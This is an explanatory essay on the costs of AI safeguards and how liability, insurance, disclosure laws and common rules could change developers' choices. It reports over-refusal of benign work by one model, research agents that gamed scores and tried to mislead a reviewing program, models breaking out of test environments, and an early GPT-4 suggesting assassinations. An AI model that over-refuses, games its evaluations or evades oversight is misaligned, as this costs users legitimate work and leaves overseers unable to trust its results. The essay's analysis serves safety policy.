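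Models differ greatly in how much legitimate work they refuse. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports that, when asked to screen genetic sequences for hazards, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with similar shares of the toxin sequences (83 and 76 per cent). But Sonnet also refused 38 per cent of the benign sequences and Opus only 7 per cent, so a biologist would lose far less work with Opus.

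The clearest saving has been in the computing power that safeguards need. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations for help with weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version increased the computing power needed by 23.7 per cent, and the new one adds about 1 per cent. The new version screens every conversation with a light check that reuses calculations the model has already made, and passes only the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computing power. In a month of live use, the system refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries, a rate 87 per cent lower than the original's. These are the company's own figures for a single safeguard, but they show how quickly engineers can reduce the computing power a safeguard needs.

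Olson, in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, compares investment in safety roles to "a rounding error" beside the spending on more powerful systems. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives Olson's count as roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent, though the figure depends on who counts as safety staff. Money isn't the only constraint. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising ideas for alignment research than people to pursue them.

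Delay, such as Anthropic's April freeze, is the hardest part to measure, because its cost depends on what rivals do in the meantime.

### What a good safeguard should achieve

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) treat these losses in performance as a design problem. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, they want developers to "expand the Pareto frontier", the set of designs in which safety can be increased only by reducing performance. Choosing between Huang's blunt refusals and reasoned refusals only trades safety against performance. A better method gives more safety at the same performance, or the same safety with less loss of performance.

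Some designs improve both safety and performance. Models that write out their reasoning often perform better, and people can check that reasoning for signs of trouble. An AI agent that asks permission before every important step is also safer, but users may find the requests tiresome once agents become reliable.

Shah and colleagues also want developers to measure the tradeoff on tasks as close as possible to real use. Developers can't learn from a maths test that a monitoring system slows down replies, reads private conversations or sometimes breaks down. A developer that discovers these problems only after launch may switch the safeguard off.

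### Sharing methods and tests

The main argument for giving away a good safety method is that others can cheaply copy what was expensive to develop. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) released an AI agent that repairs safety failures in language models with little human help. Anthropic has released Petri, a tool that uses AI agents to test other models in simulated situations and look for bad behaviour. A small company without a safety team can use both tools, and a large company that adopts a safeguard loses less ground to its rivals if they adopt it too.

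But alignment research can also make AI more capable. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that a model that does what its developer wants is a better product, so companies already have a reason to pay for much of this work. The paper cites an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating leading figures in AI and named them.

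Guest and colleagues advise governments and charities to fund work that reduces risk a lot relative to how much it improves the product. They also suggest considering whether to share a finding only with groups that work on safety if it would also help people build more powerful systems.

### Automated safety research

AI could also do the research itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten failures in small open models, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, checked the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions, and a method didn't count if it significantly damaged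 the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not targeted and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20 per cent.

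Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, supplied the human ideas and had up to eight hours for each one. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven failures the humans worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a person $150, so five agents needed about $130 to overtake the best human idea, while a single human idea could cost up to $1,200. The $130 excludes the cost of the processors that trained the models. The comparison also favours the agents because the humans couldn't see their results and revise, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

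A harder test used a model close to the frontier. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65 per cent on a behavioural audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. However, Sonnet had been optimising for that same audit, which covered only the ten failures.

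Agents can improve only what someone can measure. Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare failures have no benchmark, and that some may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, which makes each experiment on them slow. Alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

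The agents also cheated on 39 of 1,601 methods, usually by resubmitting the same method to try for a lucky score. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposal. None of these cases led to a reported result, but an agent that tried harder to hide its cheating might have succeeded.

For now, automated research makes it cheaper to fix known faults. It helps developers much less with deciding whether an unfamiliar model is safe to release, which is the cause of most long delays.

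### When a lower price is still too high

The firm in the running example refused a safeguard worth $10 billion to it, because the safeguard cost $5 billion directly and another $10 billion in market position. If better methods and automated research cut the direct cost by 80 per cent, to $1 billion, the total would still be $11 billion and the firm would still refuse.

Now suppose the new safeguard also takes half as long, which halves the loss of market position to $5 billion. The total cost falls to $6 billion and the firm adopts the safeguard, although a careless firm would still refuse.

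The faster safeguard also ends the prisoner's dilemma between the two firms. The table shows how much a firm gains compared with the case where both launch at once.

| | Rival adopts | Rival launches at once |
|---|---|---|
| Firm adopts the cheaper safeguard | +$19 billion | −$1 billion |
| Firm launches instead | +$20 billion | 0 |
| Firm adopts the cheaper and faster safeguard | +$19 billion | +$4 billion |
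| Firm launches instead | +$15 billion | 0 |

Each firm does better by adopting the faster safeguard, but with the one that is only cheaper, each does better by launching without it, whatever its rival does. Research on safety costs should therefore aim above all to save time, for example with tests that run during training instead of after it.

### Subsidised computing power

Safety tests need the same processors as training, so a government could offer developers cheaper computing power and hope that they use some of it for safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how developers would use it.

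In the model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, which helps it win the race, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. Better performance can also make a system harder to keep safe. If all developers are alike and pay the same price, cheaper computing power makes the world safer only when

α > θ × β

Here α and β are how fast safety and performance, respectively, grow with the computing power devoted to each, and θ is how strongly extra performance undermines safety.

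Suppose α and β are both 0.5, the odds that a developer avoids a disaster are 9 to 1, and the developer then doubles its computing power for both safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, the odds improve to 10.7 to 1. If θ is 1.5, they worsen to 7.6 to 1, because the extra performance creates danger faster than the extra safety work removes it. There is far less research on how safety grows with computing power than on how performance does, so a government couldn't be confident which case applied.

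In the model, subsidising only the most careful developer works if the subsidy is enormous, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. Even an enormous subsidy fails if the developer values greater capability for its own sake.

A modest subsidy to the more careful developer can increase the risk of disaster if that developer is only somewhat more careful than its rival. The rival may cut corners to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for the added danger. When "careful" means that a developer expects to lose more from a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the less careful one, which then feels less pressure to cut corners. Jensen and colleagues reached these results by solving the model for many sets of numbers and did not test them on real companies.

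A subsidy that pays only for safety tests looks more promising, but a developer that had already planned to pay for those tests could use the processors this frees to train a more powerful model. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a developer commits to a level of safety in return for the subsidy. Such a contract would have to cover the developer's total safety effort, because a receipt for the subsidised tests wouldn't show whether the developer had cut other safety work.

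### The offset effect

The same thing can happen without a subsidy. In the offset effect, a developer uses a gain in safety to move faster or release something more powerful, which cancels some or all of the gain.

Guest and colleagues describe an especially bad version, the "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else. Suppose a new model would earn the firm $30 billion but has a 5 per cent chance of causing the $10 trillion catastrophe. The firm would bear a tenth of the loss, so its expected loss is $50 billion and it doesn't release the model. If a new safeguard cuts the chance to 2 per cent, the firm's expected loss falls to $20 billion and it releases the model. The expected loss to the world is then $200 billion. Even if customers gain $50 billion on top of the firm's $30 billion, the world is an expected $120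 billion worse off than if nobody had invented the safeguard.

The best-known evidence on offsetting comes from road safety. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, so that extra pedestrian deaths cancelled out the lives saved inside cars. But in a 2003 study of US seat-belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that the laws saved lives overall, with no significant evidence that drivers in seat belts put other people in more danger. Full offsetting is therefore far from inevitable. Still, an AI developer has more reason than a driver to respond to a safety improvement by moving faster, because most of the danger falls on others, whereas a reckless driver risks his own life.

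In AI, the evidence is only suggestive. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on their safety practices, describes Anthropic's Mythos as a system with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit software flaws, and lists it among the models that companies thought too consequential to release without robust restrictions. In June, Anthropic publicly released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds. The safeguards helped turn a restricted technology into a public product. Safeguards are partly meant to allow such releases, so this one counts as an offset only to the extent that wider access brought back the risk the safeguards had removed, and no published figure establishes how much it did.

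The index also reports that Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Some of these companies did so while safeguards were getting cheaper, as one would expect if they were offsetting. But some cited their competitors' behaviour, and competition would explain the change equally well.

### Telling adoption from offset

An outsider should first check whether the developer uses the safeguard, because a method that appears only in a research paper hasn't made anyone safer yet. Anthropic's classifier passes this test because the company ran it on a month of real traffic. The outsider should then look at what else changed when safety became cheaper.

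| What to check | Sign of adoption | Sign of offset |
|---|---|---|
| Money and processors saved | Pay for further safeguards | Go into training or serving more powerful models |
| Time for testing before release | Stays the same, with more tests | Shrinks as each test gets faster |
| Conditions for release | Stay fixed | Loosen as safeguards improve |
| Total risk after safeguards | Falls from one model to the next | Stays level or rises |

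The last row matters most, because a developer can shorten its testing for good reasons, such as automating a slow step. It is also the hardest row to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size or training time of several of their largest models. Outsiders can still estimate the computing power used in training and compare it with what a company says about its safety work.

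Conditions for release are easier to follow if a company states them in numbers, as the Future of Life Institute recommends. For example, a developer might announce that it won't release a model that helps amateurs complete more than 10 per cent of the steps towards making a dangerous virus, measured with all safeguards switched on. If a better filter brings the next model down from 9 to 3 per cent, the developer has made its models safer. If the model after that is far more capable and scores 9 per cent again, the developer has kept its promise but used the whole safety gain to release a more capable model.

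## Rules, liability and insurance for developers who accept the risk

A developer that uses every safety gain to build a more capable model, or still finds a safeguard too expensive, may fully understand the risk it is taking. Courts, insurers and governments can change its decision by making it pay for the risk or by forbidding it to go ahead without the safeguard.

### Liability after the event

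Liability obliges a developer to compensate the people its AI harms. Under the ordinary rule, negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a developer is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. This is close to the safeguard inequality without s, because the court counts everyone's losses, not only the defendant's. The firm in the running example refused a delay that would have cost $15 billion and was worth $100 billion to the world, so by Hand's reasoning it was negligent.

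Victims would struggle to prove negligence. They have to name a precaution that the firm should have taken and show that leaving it out caused the harm, and such a new field has little settled practice to compare with. Under strict liability, which US courts have long applied to blasting with explosives, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The firm then has a reason to look for precautions that a court might not think of, and to consider whether the launch is worth the risk.

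Both rules work best when the firm can afford to pay for the harm. Suppose a cyberattack by an AI would cost other people $500 billion and the firm $50 billion in lost business, and a $3 billion safeguard would make the attack 1 percentage point less likely. Without liability, the safeguard is worth $0.5 billion to the firm, less than its price, so the firm refuses it. If the firm had to compensate everyone else in full, the safeguard would be worth $5.5 billion and the firm would adopt it.

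Liability gives the firm no extra reason to prevent the $10 trillion catastrophe. The firm is worth $1 trillion and already expects to lose all of it in that case, so a court award would cost it nothing more. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof, meaning that it can't afford to pay what a court awards. A smaller firm has even less to lose. A start-up worth $2 billion would value the same 1-point reduction at only $20 million. A bad enough catastrophe might also leave no court to hear the case.

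Punitive damages, which courts add to compensation mainly when the defendant was at least reckless, can't overcome this limit if they are awarded after the catastrophe. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed using them earlier, in lawsuits over smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose that skipping the delay also makes a $100 million accident 20 percentage points more likely. If the firm expected to pay more than $25 billion in punitive damages for that accident, skipping the delay would add more than $5 billion to its expected costs, so it would choose the delay. The firm can pay $25 billion, unlike the $10 trillion.

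But it is 250 times the harm the accident did. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Huge awards for near misses would also give developers a strong reason to hide those incidents.

### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance makes developers pay before anything has gone wrong. A government could forbid them from releasing a frontier model without catastrophe insurance, and insurers would charge more to developers they considered dangerous. This affects careless developers too, because the premium depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk, not the developer's.

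Suppose the firm had to insure losses beyond its own $1 trillion, up to some limit. Skipping the delay makes the catastrophe 1 percentage point more likely, so the insurer would raise the premium by 1 per cent of the limit. The increase would change the firm's decision only if it exceeded $5 billion, which requires a limit above $500 billion. The American scheme for nuclear accidents, to which all reactor operators contribute, can pay out about $16 billion. With that limit, the premium would rise by $160 million, enough to make the firm check an internet connection before a test but not enough to make it delay a model.

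An insurer could also refuse cover until the firm adopts the safeguard. But the insurer would risk only its $16 billion, so it has little reason of its own to insist on an expensive delay and lose a customer.

Insurance can also make a developer less careful because someone else pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when insurers reduce harm despite this. Insurers can charge riskier customers more, leave part of each loss with the customer, inspect safety practices, and refuse to pay if the customer broke the policy's terms. Some have funded safety research or lobbied for stricter laws. Others have underpriced their policies to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information to avoid liability.

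According to Trout, insurance helps most where other pressures towards safety are weak. If a product injures its buyers, the maker loses sales even without an insurer. That pressure is much weaker when an accident hurts outsiders, and people also tend to misjudge rare disasters. Trout finds both problems at frontier developers, along with a race for market share and overconfident founders.

Whether insurers realise this potential depends on the kind of customer, risk and insurer, and on how the insurance market works. Trout doesn't expect it to happen by default and recommends a narrow mandate. A few major developers would have to buy cover from one specialised insurer for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A developer couldn't use a pure captive, an insurer that it owns, because the company would still bear the risk. With a single insurer, developers also couldn't shop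 around for the one that scrutinises them least.

Ideally this insurer would be a mutual, which its customers own together. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, so it would want them to be careful. But all the developers would also gain from low premiums and easy conditions, so a regulator would have to watch the mutual as well. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

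Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to calculate a premium from. If the insurer believed that the delay cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points instead of 1, even a $500 billion policy would add only $0.5 billion to the price of skipping the delay. Insurance therefore works better for risks that show up in frequent small incidents, such as models breaking out of tests, than for a disaster without warning signs.

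### Disclosure and audit

Current laws on frontier AI rely mostly on disclosure. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The table covers two of these state laws and the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks.

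| Law | In force | Main duties of the largest developers | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Broadly the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
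| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Test models; assess and reduce "systemic" risks; report serious incidents; protect models from theft | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are trivial compared with the $15 billion that a delay would cost. The European fine is larger, at $3 billion for a company with a turnover of $100 billion, but still below the $5 billion that would change the firm's decision. The European Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market, which could cost a developer much more than the fine.

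The European rules also require a developer to reduce the risks it finds, whereas SB 53 mainly requires it to publish its plans and keep to them. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that California has no safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release. A company can write an undemanding framework and follow it. It can also loosen the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

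Disclosure still strengthens the other instruments. Victims can quote a published framework in court as evidence of what the developer considered reasonable, and insurers can use incident reports to set premiums. An employee who sees the company break its own rules can report it as a violation of the law, with some protection against dismissal. These effects make recklessness more expensive for developers, though nobody has measured by how much.

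Audits could test whether the published claims are true. California has passed two laws on auditing, but neither requires developers to be audited. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme of government-approved auditors, and a company that uses one can cite this in its defence if sued. AB 1405 will require AI auditors, from 2029, to register and meet standards of independence. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on compulsory verification, auditors who work inside the companies, and emergency shutdown.

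An auditor also needs access to the model and a standard to judge it by. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law because the evaluations and third-party audits it calls for depend on groundwork that OpenAI did not describe. If Congress required audits before that groundwork was done, auditors could check little more than whether the developer had completed its own paperwork.

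Companies help shape the laws that would restrain them. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut down a model promptly. Its milder successor, SB 53, lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). A June proposal in Congress would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

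Large companies can also gain from a strict law if it is too expensive for their smaller competitors. If an audit cost $2 million, a trillion-dollar firm could easily afford it, but a careful laboratory with a budget of $20 million would have to spend a tenth of that budget. California and New York avoid this by reserving their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a small firm can also be careless with a dangerous model, and small firms are the least able to pay damages. It would be better to require a cheap test from every developer whose model might be dangerous, and a full audit only from those whose models do badly.

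### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signers as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

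The Accord describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it breaks into other people's systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent outsider checks them again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

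These layers would have been useful before the 2026 cybersecurity tests, when nobody checked whether the test machines could reach the internet. But the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no legal duties and has no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

Connor Martin used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US Treasury. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he notes that the pact's signers say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise worded that way. The signers use "will" only for their plan to meet regularly and set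 standards.

Those meetings could be the most important part. The Accord says the four layers might eventually become law, and if they do, legislators may well start from the standards the six companies have written. The companies know the technology best, but none has a reason to propose a standard it would fail.

In the running example, the Accord would leave the two firms in their prisoner's dilemma, since it doesn't make either of them delay.

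### A rule that binds every developer

If a common rule makes the rival wait too, the firm loses no business to the rival, and the delay costs $5 billion instead of $15 billion. The safeguard is worth more than that to the firm, so the firm is better off under the rule even if it cares about nobody else. A reckless firm can therefore sincerely support a rule requiring a safeguard that it refuses to adopt alone.

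A firm will also be tempted to cheat, because secretly launching early while its rival obeys still gains it $5 billion. The penalty therefore has to exceed $5 billion if the regulator always catches cheats, and $10 billion if it catches half of them. At California's maximum of $1 million per violation, reaching $10 billion would take 10,000 violations. The law could instead require a regulator to approve each model before release, as medicines regulators approve drugs. An unapproved model would then win no customers, and the size of the fine would matter less. But approval before release comes too late to prevent harm during training and testing, which is when the 2026 break-ins happened.

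The companies might break competition law if they wrote such a rule by themselves, because it would be an agreement between competitors to delay their products. Amodei has asked the government to waive antitrust restrictions so that companies can cooperate on safety.

### Gan's estimate of what a common rule could do

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a race model somewhat like those described earlier to quantify the effects of a common rule. In the model, three laboratories develop AI from the point where it can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, each laboratory uses 50 per cent of its computing power to make AI more capable, 5 per cent for safety and the rest to serve customers. At that speed, development takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe.

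Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which based both figures on judgement. In the model, slower development is safer because safety research has more time to accumulate before AI reaches each new level. But waiting also adds risk, because the laboratories spend longer with AI that is already dangerous.

A laboratory speeds up until the danger that a further month's gain would add becomes too great. For a racing laboratory, that limit is

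N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of laboratories (3), and r is how much less a laboratory values income for each month's wait (0.25 per cent). π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner (0.5), and κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning (0.075). The limit is about 8.3 per cent, of which 7.5 percentage points come from the contest for the prize. At that limit, a further month's delay by all three laboratories would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25 to about 27 per cent, but none of them slows down. Under a common rule, no laboratory can gain a lead, and each counts the whole danger instead of a third of it, so the limit falls to r, or 0.25 per cent.

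| What the laboratories do | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All three race | 75% |
| One slows to the pace of the common rule and the others respond | 57% |
| All three race, but each must put 25% of its computing power into safety | 53.6% |
| All follow a common rule that may delay AI by at most 12 months | 47% |
| All follow a common rule with no deadline | 5.8% |
| All follow a common rule with no deadline and put 25% into safety | 4.1% |

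Forcing the laboratories to spend five times as much on safety helps, but they offset part of the gain by moving computing power from customers to capability research, whose share rises from 50 to 75 per cent. When one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the world gets about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule. The Accord does not slow the race in the model, because it sets no limit on speed. Its audits could still reduce the risk by improving safety work, but Gan doesn't try to measure that effect.

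The most effective rule lengthens AI development from 18 months to 69 and nearly halts capability research, leaving it 0.06 per cent of computing power. A rule that delayed AI by no more than a year would be far easier to pass, but in the model it leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent. The benefit shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21, which is still very large. The contest also accounts for less of the gap between racing and the common rule, 44 per cent instead of 65, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the contest and each laboratory's neglect of the others' losses. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, the model can't explain why the laboratories would choose the assumed racing speed. The median AI researcher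 in the 2023 survey put the risk at 5 per cent, though that estimate didn't assume such a fast takeoff.

Gan set the strength of competition in the model so that racing laboratories would spend exactly 50 per cent on capability research. The model therefore can't show that real companies race this fast. It can only show what a rule might achieve if they do. It also assumes that the danger ends when the race ends, and it leaves out foreign competitors.

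The model's probability of catastrophe also depends on the number of laboratories, falling to 53 per cent with two and rising to 81 per cent with four or five. A burdensome rule that drove out small competitors might therefore slow the race. This is awkward for anyone who worries about large companies shaping the rules in their own favour, but the surviving companies would also gain more power over prices and politicians, which the model doesn't include.

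Another result is that the race would slow just as much if every laboratory instantly published all its findings about capability, since nobody could then get ahead. In practice, companies would publish late and keep some research private. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals and people who want to do harm.

### Foreign rivals and the choice of measure

A national rule doesn't bind developers abroad. If both firms in the running example have to delay, and a foreign company uses the time to take $4 billion of business from each, the delay costs each firm $9 billion, and both still gain from the rule. If the foreign company takes $6 billion from each, the delay costs each firm $11 billion, and both will lobby against the rule even though it is still worth far more than that to the world. The rule is worth less to the world if the foreign company is the more dangerous developer.

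The further behind foreign rivals are, the longer a country can delay without losing much. A government can also make foreign developers follow its rules if they want to sell to its citizens, as the EU does. But stopping a foreign state from building dangerous AI for its own use would take an international agreement. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) recognises that no state or company can manage all these risks alone, but that recognition doesn't commit any developer to slow down.

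Rules can also fail by limiting the wrong thing. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that is easy to state and check. But a developer can make a model more capable after training by giving it more computing time for each question, and better methods can produce a dangerous model with less computing power. A limit on capability research, like the one in Gan's model, would tempt companies to relabel that research as safety research, since the two overlap.

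The same difficulty affects recent proposals to limit capability directly. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders suggested agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, possibly measured by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that companies could easily game that measure. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, but Congress has not passed it.

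A regulator can make its rules harder to game by using several measures and changing some of the tests without notice. It also needs the power to revise a threshold quickly, but it should publish its reasons so that companies can't quietly negotiate a higher one.

### Signs of paper compliance

A reckless developer may follow the wording of a rule without changing anything important. The simplest check is to ask it to name one model that it delayed, altered or withheld because of the rule. If it can't, its models may all have been safe, but that becomes hard to believe after several years of increasingly powerful releases.

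The value of an audit also depends on what the auditor did. An auditor who confirms that a company's safety committee met four times has learned little about whether its model can help someone make a virus. An audit deserves more trust if the auditor chose the tests, had the same access as the company's own staff, and finished before the launch, and less if the company can edit the report or drop the auditor after a bad result.

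Martin's former office could accept only agreements that were effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, and these criteria suit AI rules too. The commitment "We take appropriate measures against misuse" does not meet them, because no outsider could show that it was false. A numerical limit on how much a model may help amateurs can meet them if someone other than the developer runs the test and a regulator can stop the release.

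A developer that tests powerful models every day and reports no incidents for a year has either been very lucky or has not looked for them. Anthropic took seven months to discover one of its own break-ins, so a regulator should ask how the developer searches its records, who reads the alerts, and how long it took to notice the last problem. If a developer raises its danger threshold shortly before a new model would have crossed it, the developer should have to show the test results that justify the change.

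## Keeping dangerous capability from people who want harm

Audits, fines and insurance premiums influence developers because developers want to stay in business. These measures have little effect on someone who wants a catastrophe, so the remedy for malicious actors is to deny them the means to cause one.

### Who would want mass death

Torres imagines a world in which everyone owns a "doomsday button" and considers who would press it. Anyone who wants human extinction must be willing to die and must want everyone else to die too, and very few people or groups meet both conditions. Most terrorists and states have aims that require the world to survive, and even a suicide bomber usually dies so that a larger group can prosper. Torres knows of no notable group that wanted to kill both itself and everyone else. In 1997, 39 members of the American cult Heaven's Gate killed themselves but attacked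 nobody. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to start an apocalypse, but expected its own members to survive.

Torres still finds five types of agent that might press the button: superintelligent AI, religious terrorists, radical environmentalists, rogue states, and individuals with private motives. Some would aim to end civilisation rather than humanity. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", for example, wanted to destroy industrial society. Marvin Heemeyer, a welder in Colorado, had fought his town for years over zoning. In 2004 he armoured a bulldozer and demolished one building after another, and he was the only person who died. Torres suspects that individuals with private motives are the most numerous type, but nobody knows what people like Heemeyer would have done with a far more powerful weapon.

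In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". Their motives might be hatred, revenge, delusion or a wish to see what happens. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, or more than 8,000 people worldwide. The figure is a guess. If it is roughly right, civilisation has survived these people mainly because hardly any of them could destroy even one city.

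People can also cause mass death while pursuing other goals. Critch and Tsimerman count an extinction as intentional even if the killers meant to kill only some people and the rest died as a result. In their story about states, automated drone armies answer each border violation with a larger attack until almost everyone is dead. In their story about institutions, a robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen and hopes to bargain with a vaccine that only its staff have. Of the human killers in their stories, only those acting as individuals want everybody dead. In the fourth story of intentional extinction, AI systems exterminate people to use them as raw material. Nobody can keep a capability from an AI that already has it, so the remedy is for developers to align the system and limit what it can reach.

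Criminals who want money are far more common than people who want mass death. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes a mother who lost $15,000 to a fraudster using an AI imitation of her daughter, and a Swiss businessman who sent several million francs to someone using a clone of his partner's voice. Fraudsters need working banks and victims with savings, so a catastrophe would ruin their business. Ordinary policing and better ways to confirm a caller's identity are suitable remedies for such fraud. But a thief who doesn't want a catastrophe could still steal a powerful model and sell it to someone who does.

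### Why the other remedies fail

Information can help an attacker as much as a defender. Bostrom illustrates the problem with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and tried to persuade colleagues not to publish research on it. Few would listen unless he explained why, but explaining spread the idea.

Making safeguards cheaper can persuade a developer to add them to a model that an attacker hopes to use, but the attacker would refuse safeguards even if they were free. Many measures that stop malicious users depend on a developer that is neither careless nor reckless.

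Punishment deters people who have something to lose. Bostrom argues that deterrence would be inadequate for a sufficiently destructive technology, even if the police were certain to catch every attacker, because a few people would accept the punishment.

Governments can try to reduce the number of people who want mass harm, but Bostrom expects this to help surprisingly little against a weapon that anyone can use. He estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would use such a weapon, would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Suppose that there are 10,000 such people, and that the number of attacks needed to devastate civilisation is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, or 1,000 and 10,000. Cutting the attackers to 5,000 would prevent devastation only if more than 5,000 attacks were needed. The chance of that is about 7.5 per cent if the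 odds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had money, followers and time, which most would-be mass killers lack. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, calls its biological weapons programme the most extensive yet discovered outside a state. The cult grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio in the 1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and two dozen or so properties in Japan, as well as offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It spent millions of dollars on its weapons programmes and bought a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union. The head of its biological work had studied virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a medical doctor. About a dozen people close to the leader, Shoko Asahara, carried out the crimes.

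Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks in the early 1990s appear to have harmed nobody. In March 1995 the cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* puts the toll at 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured. The attack was a terrible crime, but it fell far short of the world war that Asahara, the cult's leader, had hoped to start.

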